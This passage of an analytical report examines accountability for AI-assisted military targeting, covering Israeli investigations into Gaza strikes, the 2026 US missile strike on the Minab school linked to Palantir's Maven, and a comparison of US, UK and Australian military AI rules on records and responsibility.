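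Britain, Canada and Australia called the decision "shameful", according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe* (2026). WCK demanded an independent investigation "because the IDF cannot credibly investigate its own conduct". The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026) reported that relatives of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian victim, objected to an "internal, opaque process that ends with a short statement". Poland called on Israel to cooperate with its own investigations. The Israeli foreign ministry replied that independent prosecutors had applied the proper legal threshold, according to JNS's *Senior House Democrat*.

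An honest mistake about who is in a car is usually not a war crime, so the decision not to prosecute is defensible on the facts the IDF has published. The possibility of an honest mistake is a weaker reason not to investigate, because the military police could have tested whether the mistake was honest. The IDF treated a similar failure differently on the same day, when it opened a criminal investigation into the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab and two paramedics, citing alleged failures in coordinating the movement of the paramedics' ambulance. Its summaries do not explain why serious failures justified a criminal investigation in one case but not the other.

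### Counting the cases

The published totals are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | August 2024 | Criminal investigations ordered, including for detainee abuse and damage to property |
| More than 1,000 | April 2025 | Preliminary reviews of incidents |
| About 350 | April 2025 | Incidents under deeper fact-finding |
| About 150 | August 2026 | Fact-finding reviews completed and sent to prosecutors |
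| 5 | August 2026 | Decisions announced together: two criminal investigations opened, three refused |
| 10 and 2 | August 2026 | Soldiers indicted and soldiers convicted |

The Jerusalem Post estimated the figures for April 2025, and the others come from the IDF or Just Security. The Post's later report described the 150 cases as under criminal investigation, but the IDF counted only completed fact-finding reviews. Most of the 74 criminal investigations probably never went through the FFAM, since prosecutors send suspected looting and abuse directly to the police.

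Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, found 52 cases up to June 2025 in which English-language media had reported that the military was investigating or would do so. In 46 of them, or 88 per cent, the military had found no fault or had reported no outcome. The charity's method misses cases that never reached the press and counts a case as unresolved if prosecutors closed it without an announcement. The military's totals avoid both problems, but outsiders cannot check them because the military has not published a list of the 150 incidents or their outcomes. PBS noted that the military's August statement did not mention other killings it had promised to investigate, such as those of five journalists at a hospital in August 2025.

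Neither conviction concerned an attack. One soldier had stolen property in Gaza and the other had mistreated detainees. Some charges never reach a verdict. In March 2026, Offir withdrew an indictment against soldiers charged with seriously abusing a Palestinian detainee (Shany and Cohen, 2026, *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case*). His predecessor, who had brought the charges, had resigned in 2025 amid a criminal investigation into the leak of a video from the case.

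The Jerusalem Post expects the military to announce more decisions. The five so far concern deaths that drew international attention, and none mentions Lavender or the Gospel. The FFAM examines "exceptional" incidents one at a time, which suits a strike on a marked aid convoy. If Lavender wrongly marked a man because his brother had given him an old phone, his death at home would look like many others, and his relatives could not know that software was involved. To find such errors, investigators would have to sample approved targets and compare the logs with what the army later learned about the people it killed.

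## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Unlike the Israeli military in its published decisions, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation have named a targeting system as part of the problem, saying that staff relied too heavily on AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

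The Pentagon has not published that investigation, so the public knows its findings only from unnamed officials who described them to Bloomberg. A UN fact-finding mission published its own report in September 2026, and journalists and human rights groups have studied satellite images, video and the type of missile. Outsiders could work out who fired the missiles and what they hit, but they had to depend on people inside the Pentagon to learn why an American target list included a school.

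### What outsiders could establish

Two countries' air forces were attacking Iran that morning, and at first neither government claimed the strike. An Israeli military spokesperson said the army was "not aware of any" Israeli strikes in the area, according to Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026).

The type of missile was the best evidence against the United States. Iran's Mehr news agency released a video, filmed from a construction site opposite the neighbouring naval base, in which a missile dives almost vertically into the compound. Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available material, confirmed the location. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the weapons expert John Gilbert as saying that the footage "conclusively shows a Tomahawk cruise missile". Organisations that specialise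 in identifying weapons agreed.

In March, President Donald Trump said that Iran might have been responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Other nations do have Tomahawks, but Iran is not known to have any, as Anzalone pointed out in *UN Report* (2026).

Satellite images taken years before the strike show that the building could have been identified as a school. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and archived copies of it survive. None of this was secret, but the images cannot show whether any American planner looked at them.

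The pattern of explosions suggests that the missiles hit what they were aimed at. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles struck the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion. Two missiles are unlikely to have gone astray and hit the same building.

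The timing also suggests that planners had chosen the target in advance. US officials said the strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor put the attack on the school an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The UN mission gave a wider window, from 10.30 to 11.30. The attack took place on a Saturday, an ordinary school day in Iran.

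Counts of the dead vary. Iranian officials have said that more than 175 people died, and UN officials used a figure of 168 for months. In *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Shalev (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Bloomberg also reports that at least 123 children died.

### How the school became a target

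Bloomberg interviewed officials with direct involvement in the Pentagon's investigation, as well as more than two dozen other people who described targeting procedures or gave background. All of them asked it not to name them. The Los Angeles Times published the resulting account, which gives this sequence:

1. Years before the war, US intelligence classified the site as a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stands on land that used to be part of the base.
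2. The school opened and the walls went up, but nobody corrected the classification.
3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them. The system that held these remarks had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting.
4. In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. US Central Command gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's naval division.
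5. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
6. The site went through the usual stages of review. These traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders.
7. No civilian-harm specialist examined the site. Officials blamed the cuts to those teams and a decision to leave them out of the planning.

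This account is more detailed than any public US government statement, and it comes from people with access to the evidence. But the officials chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot check their account against the report. The officials may also have had reasons to stress some causes over others. Those who opposed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, for example, would have had reason to mention the missing review. The claim about the old classification is the best supported, because the satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed.

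The 2019 note matters because somebody in the US government had seen a problem with the site seven years before the attack. How damaging it is depends on what the analyst wrote. A remark that the building was now a school should have taken it off any target list, but a later reader would have learned little from a mention of a new wall and entrance on the north side. Bloomberg's sources said only that the remarks concerned modifications to the site.

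Responsibility also depends on who could have acted on the note. If the analyst had no way to correct the main database, the fault lies with whoever designed or ran the two systems. If a procedure for sending corrections existed and nobody followed it, investigators should be able to find the person responsible.

### Why the reviews did not catch the error

Several people looked at the target before the launch and none objected, apparently because they believed the entry classifying it as military. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in that classification stayed high through every stage of review.

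A long series of reviews gives little protection if everyone relies on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing an outdated entry. If they check separate sources, about 3 per cent of outdated entries will get past all five. If they all read the same entry, and so all notice the problem or all miss it, half will get through, as with a single reviewer. The task force commander in Bahrain had the same problem with Iran Air 655.

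The reviewers also had little time. According to the New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had five days and worked around the clock, a single team would have had about seven minutes for each target, and ten teams working in parallel would have had a little over an hour. An hour is enough time to look at a recent satellite image of a football pitch, but only if someone requests the image.

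Reviews by the civilian-harm team were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg considered it unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A review would have had a good chance of doing so, because the team starts by asking which civilians are nearby, and the school had been operating openly for years beside a base that the United States planned to bomb.

### What Maven contributed

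Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture that staff can use for planning, from choosing targets to commanding forces. Preparing a list of proposed targets, including working out how each fits the operation's aims, used to take hours. People involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

Nothing made public so far suggests that Maven mistook the school for a base. People had classified it as one years earlier, and the software passed that classification on. The Patriot software and Lavender, by contrast, produced the labels or scores themselves.

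Maven could still have contributed by speeding up the early stages, which let planners put together a much larger list of sites than people could have checked carefully. The existing staff might have spotted the error on a list of 100.

It may also have given people a false sense that the data had already been checked. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. In experiments on over-reliance, such as the one by Holbrook and colleagues, people deferred to a machine that disagreed with them. People at Central Command seem instead to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. A missing warning is harder to notice than bad advice because nothing appears on the screen to question.

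It is less clear what "recommended" means in the officials' account. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran campaign. If an algorithm moved the site up the list, an investigator would need to know which features it had scored. If staff had already decided to hit every building of the Guard's naval division, Maven only helped them process that decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when. That is probably true, but the people who made the final decision about Minab misidentified the target.

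### The UN mission and recklessness

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, after the crackdown on protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. Sara Hossain, a Bangladeshi lawyer, chairs the mission. In its September 2026 report, the mission also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to dismiss the mission as speaking for the Iranian government.

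The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, much of which concerns the treatment of protesters, so it is unclear from that figure how many witnesses described the school. It also studied images, videos, munitions and official Iranian statements. The United States did not cooperate with its investigation of the strike. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

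On Minab, the mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact" and found no evidence of military use. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that the law counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. An attack can therefore be indiscriminate even if the missiles are accurate, as the two at Minab were.

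The mission also concluded, in a passage Anzalone quotes, that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". This follows the ICRC's reading of Additional Protocol I, which counts recklessness as wilful. In the mission's view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

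If every reviewer was confident that the site was a base, as officials told Bloomberg, it is hard to see which of them was aware of a substantial risk that it was not. The 2019 analyst may have known of such a risk, but that person did not order the strike. A government can hold a warning in one computer and order an attack from another without any official knowing both facts. That may be enough for state responsibility, which does not always require fault, but a criminal conviction requires a person with a guilty mind.

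The case for finding recklessness is stronger higher up the chain of command. Even if only one entry in 200 was out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five wrong sites. A commander could foresee that some of the buildings would be civilian, though not which ones, if he knew that the data were old, that staff had only days to check them and that the civilian-harm team was not involved. If he then went ahead without further checks, he accepted that risk. But nobody outside the Pentagon knows what senior commanders heard about the state of the database.

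The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is well below what a criminal conviction requires. Its 18-page report is not binding, but according to Hindustan Times it adds to evidence that could eventually support a case in an international court.

The mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The officials did not include this claim in their sequence of events and traced the error to the old classification. Both explanations could be true if analysts thought the commander was in a building they already believed to be military.

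If a report did place a commander in the building, the failure would be worse. An uncorrected database entry can go unnoticed for years, but whoever made that report had presumably looked at the building recently. An investigator would want to see the report and know its source and date. The mission had no access to American files, so the claim that such a report existed needs more support than the mission's findings about the explosions.

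### Who was supposed to check the data

Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company spokesperson added that nothing showed that its software was at fault. Testing the claim about Palantir's duties requires different evidence from testing the claim about what caused the strike.

The claim about duties depends on the contract. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. The word "primary" leaves open whether Palantir has a secondary duty, such as warning users that a classification has not changed for years. The same people said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them.

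The officials could not say why some staff thought Maven would catch stale data. Those staff might have heard it in a sales presentation or a training course, or assumed it because the system combined so many sources. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir. Some work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running on secure networks. They may know how staff used Maven and whether anyone told staff what it did not check.

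Palantir's claim about causes is much weaker. It relies on a lack of public evidence, which outsiders cannot remedy because the full investigation is secret. "At fault" is also a narrow test, because a program can work as its makers intended and still make an error more likely. The Aegis displays did so by leaving altitude off the large screens.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were technically possible and that the staff's expectations were not absurd. It does not prove that leaving the checks out earlier was negligent. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

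Even the new functions might have missed the school. Maven could have checked the classification against the 2018 satellite image only if it had access to it, and could have found the analyst's remarks only if the system that held them was among its 150 inputs. If Maven had access to both, the case for building the check earlier is much stronger.

Based on the facts published so far, the US government bears most of the responsibility. Its agencies kept the database, failed to pass on the note, set the pace and left out the civilian-harm team. American forces fired the missiles, so the state is answerable for the attack whatever the terms of Palantir's contract. The contract could still determine whether the company shares the blame, and show whether the Pentagon paid for a check it did not get or never asked for one.

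### Records that would settle who relied on what

Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for an inquiry into how AI may have affected each step, from gathering intelligence to choosing the target and taking precautions. To do that, investigators would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What it could establish | What has emerged so far |
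|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the database entry | Who classified the site, from which images, and when anyone last reviewed it | Officials described an old, uncorrected classification |
| The analyst's 2019 remarks | Whether the analyst recognised a school, and who could read the note | Bloomberg's sources say that the note exists |
| Maven's display and activity logs | Whether the screen showed the age of the data, and which files each user opened | It is unclear what Maven stored |
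| Approval records | Who approved the site at each stage, and on what evidence | Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike |
| Contract, manuals and training material | Whether anyone promised that Maven would flag stale data | Two people described the terms on data quality |
| The version of Maven in use on 28 February | Whether it could have flagged this entry | Palantir has since changed the software |

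The display and activity logs would best help investigators distinguish between the possible failures. If an imagery specialist opened a recent picture of the school and approved the target anyway, that would be a serious personal failure. If the screen showed only "Revolutionary Guard facility, high confidence", with no date and no link to an image, the people who designed and accepted that display would bear more of the responsibility. If a recent image was one click away and nobody in the chain opened it, investigators would look at the deadline and at whoever set it.

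Investigators need the training slides, emails and interviews to learn what people expected of the software, because logs cannot show this. An officer who says "I thought Maven checked for that" may be repeating what an instructor told him or making an excuse afterwards, and a dated slide would help investigators tell which.

The software version is the easiest of these records to lose. An update can change how Maven displays a target, so investigators who open the Minab entry on today's system may see warnings that did not exist in February. They need a preserved copy of the old version with the data it held on the day of the strike. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon or Palantir kept one.

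The Pentagon evidently had some good records, because some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. They could have learned this by matching the school's location with the aim points of that morning's missiles.

### An investigation that nobody may read

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Cooper ordered the full investigation that month. He heads the command that carried out the attack, so the investigation began with the same lack of independence as Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes. Reuters has since reported that the Pentagon moved the investigation to a higher level.

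The dates that followed are hard to reconcile with an investigation that simply needed more time:

- **19 May** Cooper told Congress that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. He called the case "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base.
- **19 June** The investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).
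- **24 June** Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."
- **13 July** More than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing.
- **14 July** Trump told Fox News that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.
- **September** Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for several months. The Pentagon again said that the incident was under investigation.

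The Pentagon also delayed a review of the intelligence connected with the strike, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Cooper's description of the site explains how the error arose better than it explains the delay in describing that error. The missile base next door was a real military target, and the other detonation points suggest that US forces attacked it too. But the school had its own walls and entrances and was still a civilian building.

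In October, Bloomberg reported a political reason for the delay. Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon personnel that they intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. The anonymous sources said that nobody had made a final decision on the timing. The Pentagon said it had "no updates to announce at this time". Mark Esper, Secretary of Defense in Trump's first term, said that the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

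The US military has acknowledged errors much faster in the past. McKenzie admitted the Kabul mistake within 19 days, under pressure from press investigations. The public evidence in the Minab case was at least as strong by mid-March, but the Pentagon had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September.

It has also finished another inquiry from the same war, into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of the families on its investigation, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* drew on a heavily redacted copy of the report, nearly 400 pages long. Relatives complained of a lack of accountability, and the Army had not made that report public either. But they spent hours with an officer they could question, and the families in Minab have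 had no comparable chance.

Some secrecy is legitimate because the report probably describes how the United States gathers intelligence and chooses targets, and the fighting with Iran might resume. The senators allowed for this by asking only for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repeat. An unclassified summary could state that the school was on the target list because of an outdated entry, how many reviews the entry passed, and which office was responsible for correcting it. Iran would learn little from this beyond what Bloomberg has already reported.

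Keeping the report secret also leaves Palantir's defence untested. Publishing the investigators' reasons would help the company if they cleared Maven. If they found that Maven's design had misled people, other armed forces that use the software or are thinking of buying it would need to know.

### Attempts in Congress to force a release

Members of both chambers tried to use the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to get the report. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version contains a provision by Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations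 of civilian harm.

The House provision has a large loophole because its 30-day deadline starts only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. Officials had described the report as nearly finished for months while the department's spokespeople called the investigation ongoing, so the 30 days might never begin. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The provision also sends the report to a committee, which could choose not to publish it.

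The House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked theirs the same month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. This also held up the language that would have forced the Pentagon to explain the school strike. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school.

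The November elections may have changed who in Congress gets to question the Pentagon. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, expected Democrats to take control of both chambers by wide margins and said they had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. It called the future of the defence bill uncertain. Later that month, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text. By then there was no sign of a final law or of the Pentagon's report.

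If the negotiators fail, the provisions will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce them. The new committee chairs could also subpoena the report without waiting for a law. They should ask for the logs, the database history and the Palantir contract at the same time, because they couldn't check the investigators' conclusions from the report alone.

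## What national military rules require: the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

Whether anyone kept records that could explain the Minab strike depends partly on the Pentagon's rules. The United States has a directive on autonomous weapons, the United Kingdom has one on military AI in general, and Australia's defence scientists have published an advisory method. All three texts call for people to remain responsible for what AI does, but none requires a force to log each target that a system recommends or attacks.

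### Approving an autonomous weapon in the United States

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced his version. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate".

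The directive is most precise about approval. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The three officials check the test results, the training, the controls and the final legal review, and make sure that the weapon's users will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

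An investigator could therefore trace the decision to field a weapon to particular offices, but would find it harder to establish who was responsible for a single attack. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, but it does not give any one of them final responsibility. It also does not require a record of who activated the weapon and what that person knew.

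The senior review does not apply to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption. If so, senior officials would not have to examine classification criteria like those a descending Tornado met in 2003, although the Patriot would still need realistic testing.

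The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt from review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a review is needed. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive does not require waivers to be published.

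Data collection continues after a weapon is fielded. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing of weapons, sets the collection standards. The data might help an investigator, but their purpose is to show whether the weapon needs more testing. The directive does not list what a weapon must record during an attack or how long anyone must keep the data.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines an "unintended engagement", which includes using force against people whom commanders did not mean to target. The possible causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes and enemy jamming. But it does not require anyone to report or investigate such an event. Those duties come from other rules, including the Pentagon's directive on the law of war, which requires personnel to report suspected violations whatever weapon was involved, and the instruction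 on civilian harm that followed the Kabul strike.

### What "traceable" means at the Pentagon

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Directive 3000.09 reprints them and applies them to weapons. As worded, the principles cover all the department's AI, including decision-support systems.

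To be traceable, AI must have "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation", and the relevant personnel must understand the technology well enough. The principle mostly concerns how a system was built and how it works. An investigator could use it to request the design documents of a program that misidentified a lorry, but it would not guarantee a record of what the program displayed at the time.

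The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, went further in its 2021 Final Report and recommended audit trails from which investigators could recreate events. To do that, investigators need the inputs, outputs and user actions from a particular day as well as the design documents.

The commission could only advise, and it closed later that year, but the Pentagon has adopted part of the idea. The 2023 directive requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require enough recorded data to reconstruct an attack. A programme manager could satisfy the directive by thoroughly documenting the training data and the tests, even if the weapon overwrote its memory after every flight.

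### Targeting software outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so its treatment of target-ranking software depends on where the software runs. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator or put selected targets in order of priority. The rules on testing and clear controls apply to software that does this inside a weapon, but probably not to a similar program that runs on a headquarters server and sends the list to a pilot.

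Maven is decision-support software, and Lavender would be classed the same way if an American force used it. The Pentagon's ethical principles would cover both, but the directive's more specific duties on testing, monitoring and operator training would not.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update. The CSIS proposal could close the gap, but the Pentagon would have to decide what counts as one system. If every database that feeds the process became part of a weapon, a routine map correction might need a weapons review. A narrower rule requiring logs from any software that nominates or ranks targets would avoid this problem.

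### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to almost every kind of military AI. It covers decision-support tools, software that recognises objects in surveillance images, robots, and language models for human resources. It excludes ordinary search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

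It also goes further than the American directive in naming responsible people. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. For every agreed use of a system, the ministry must set out where people are involved and "who is ultimately responsible and accountable". It must also identify who is responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of the training data. When a system moves from its developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk.

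These rules address the "many hands problem". If nobody had tested targeting software on farm vehicles, an investigator could look up who was responsible for the test data and who accepted the system for use, but she would still have to find out who relied on it in a given strike.

JSP 936 distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do, which is recommended but not compulsory. The difference matters most for records:

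| Record or check | Status |
|---|---|
| Origin of machine-learning data, from collection until the AI uses them | Must |
| Version control over data that influence the AI's output | Must |
| A label on documents and images that AI helped to produce | Must |
| Reasons for choosing AI in higher-risk systems | Should |
| Other sources an operator could consult besides the AI's advice | Should |
| An expert's extra check on AI output behind risky decisions | Should |
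| Keeping documentation in line with existing software policy | Should |

Britain's labelling rule would have been useful in Gaza, where reports to senior Israeli commanders reportedly did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Under the rule, commanders would at least have known that AI had contributed to a report, though not necessarily which findings came from it.

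The rule on version control might also help investigate an error like the one at Minab. Read literally, it covers a database entry that software uses to recommend a building, so investigators could see when someone last changed the entry. But the rule is in a section about data for machine learning, and a unit could argue that it applies only to training and testing data.

JSP 936 sets no period for keeping records and leaves retention to other policies, some of which are internal. It also does not require a log of each recommendation and the user's response to it. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This could prevent a repeat, but the review concerns the system. JSP 936 does not specify when a harmful event requires an inquiry into people's decisions.

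Compliance depends mainly on the ministry checking itself. The executive board of each major organisation must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by "auditable evidence", to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants. Projects with critical or severe ethical risks need that official's approval, and occasionally a minister's. Large projects should have access to independent assurance.

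The ministry describes JSP 936 as, in many ways, an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Projects that cannot comply must assess and manage the additional risk. JSP 936 also notes that when software learns from data, engineers often lose the link between a system's requirements and its detailed behaviour. It calls for more testing and a recorded argument for using AI in riskier systems. That is reasonable for deciding whether to field a system, but logs become more important afterwards because nobody can work out from the design alone what the software did.

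### Australia's advisory method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Australia's defence science organisation published in 2021, came out of a workshop with more than 100 participants. It has five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Traceability concerns how people record the actions of AI, which is closer to what an investigator needs than the Pentagon's principle, which focuses on design and understanding.

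The method offers a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan in which contractors can explain how they will meet legal and ethical requirements. A project team can use these to decide what its system should log. But the method is not a binding order and was not presented as official policy, so it cannot require a unit to keep the logs or give them to an investigator.

Australia's policy on AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements on their use of AI, but it exempts the defence portfolio.

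Australia has an inquiry body outside the ordinary chain of command, the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. In 2020 its Afghanistan Inquiry, led by Paul Brereton, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people. The inquiry also found that soldiers had embellished operational reports, which is a good reason to keep system logs alongside human accounts. The inquiry began because of rumours about the soldiers' conduct, but if a bad software recommendation led to a family being killed, there might be no rumours in the unit to prompt an investigation.

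The three texts compare as follows. "Silent" means that the text itself sets no rule, though another one may.

| Question | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 | Australia's 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover decision support? | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes, as advice |
| Who must be named? | Officials who approve certain weapons; silent on individual attacks | Senior officer in each organisation; those accountable for each use | No binding rule |
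| What must be recorded? | Reasons for exemption from review; test and performance data | Origin and versions of data; AI's part in a product; silent on individual recommendations | No binding rule |
| How long must it be kept? | Silent | No period; left to other policies | No binding rule |
| What triggers a report or inquiry? | Silent on harmful events; major changes require a new review | Unacceptable behaviour requires withdrawal and review; silent on inquiries into people | No binding rule |
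| Who checks? | Senior reviewers and the testing office | Senior officers, boards and a top civil servant | No binding rule |

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently made fielding AI faster a priority. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that left the testing office with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The office kept its duties under Directive 3000.09.

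On 9 January 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda setting an "AI-first" agenda, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes. They included a new AI strategy, which aims to give users the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. At that pace, a unit could easily replace the model it used in a strike several times before an investigator examines the strike, so it becomes more important to record which version was in use.

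Hegseth also created a body that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The senior review of autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, so in principle the body might try to waive it, although the directive says only the Deputy Secretary can do so.

The department also told suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the department took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The policy does not remove any duty to keep records, but it gives suppliers less say over how the military uses their products, which makes the military's internal checks more important.

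In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which covers the whole process of choosing what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The public cannot check that assurance against the new doctrine, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

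The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June, was the most direct threat to the old rules, or chance to improve them. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had required agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses of AI. The new memorandum ordered a replacement governance policy with its own reporting requirements.

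Parts of Trump's memorandum could help investigators. It requires that no company be able to make material changes to an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For software like Maven, this should at least mean that the government knows when a supplier makes such a change, though it does not have to preserve the old version.

The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command". Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrast this with accountability to outside regulators. The obligations in the memorandum's accountability passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights of American citizens. They do not add a duty to account for foreign civilians killed in a strike. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term elsewhere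 in its public text, though a classified annex may.

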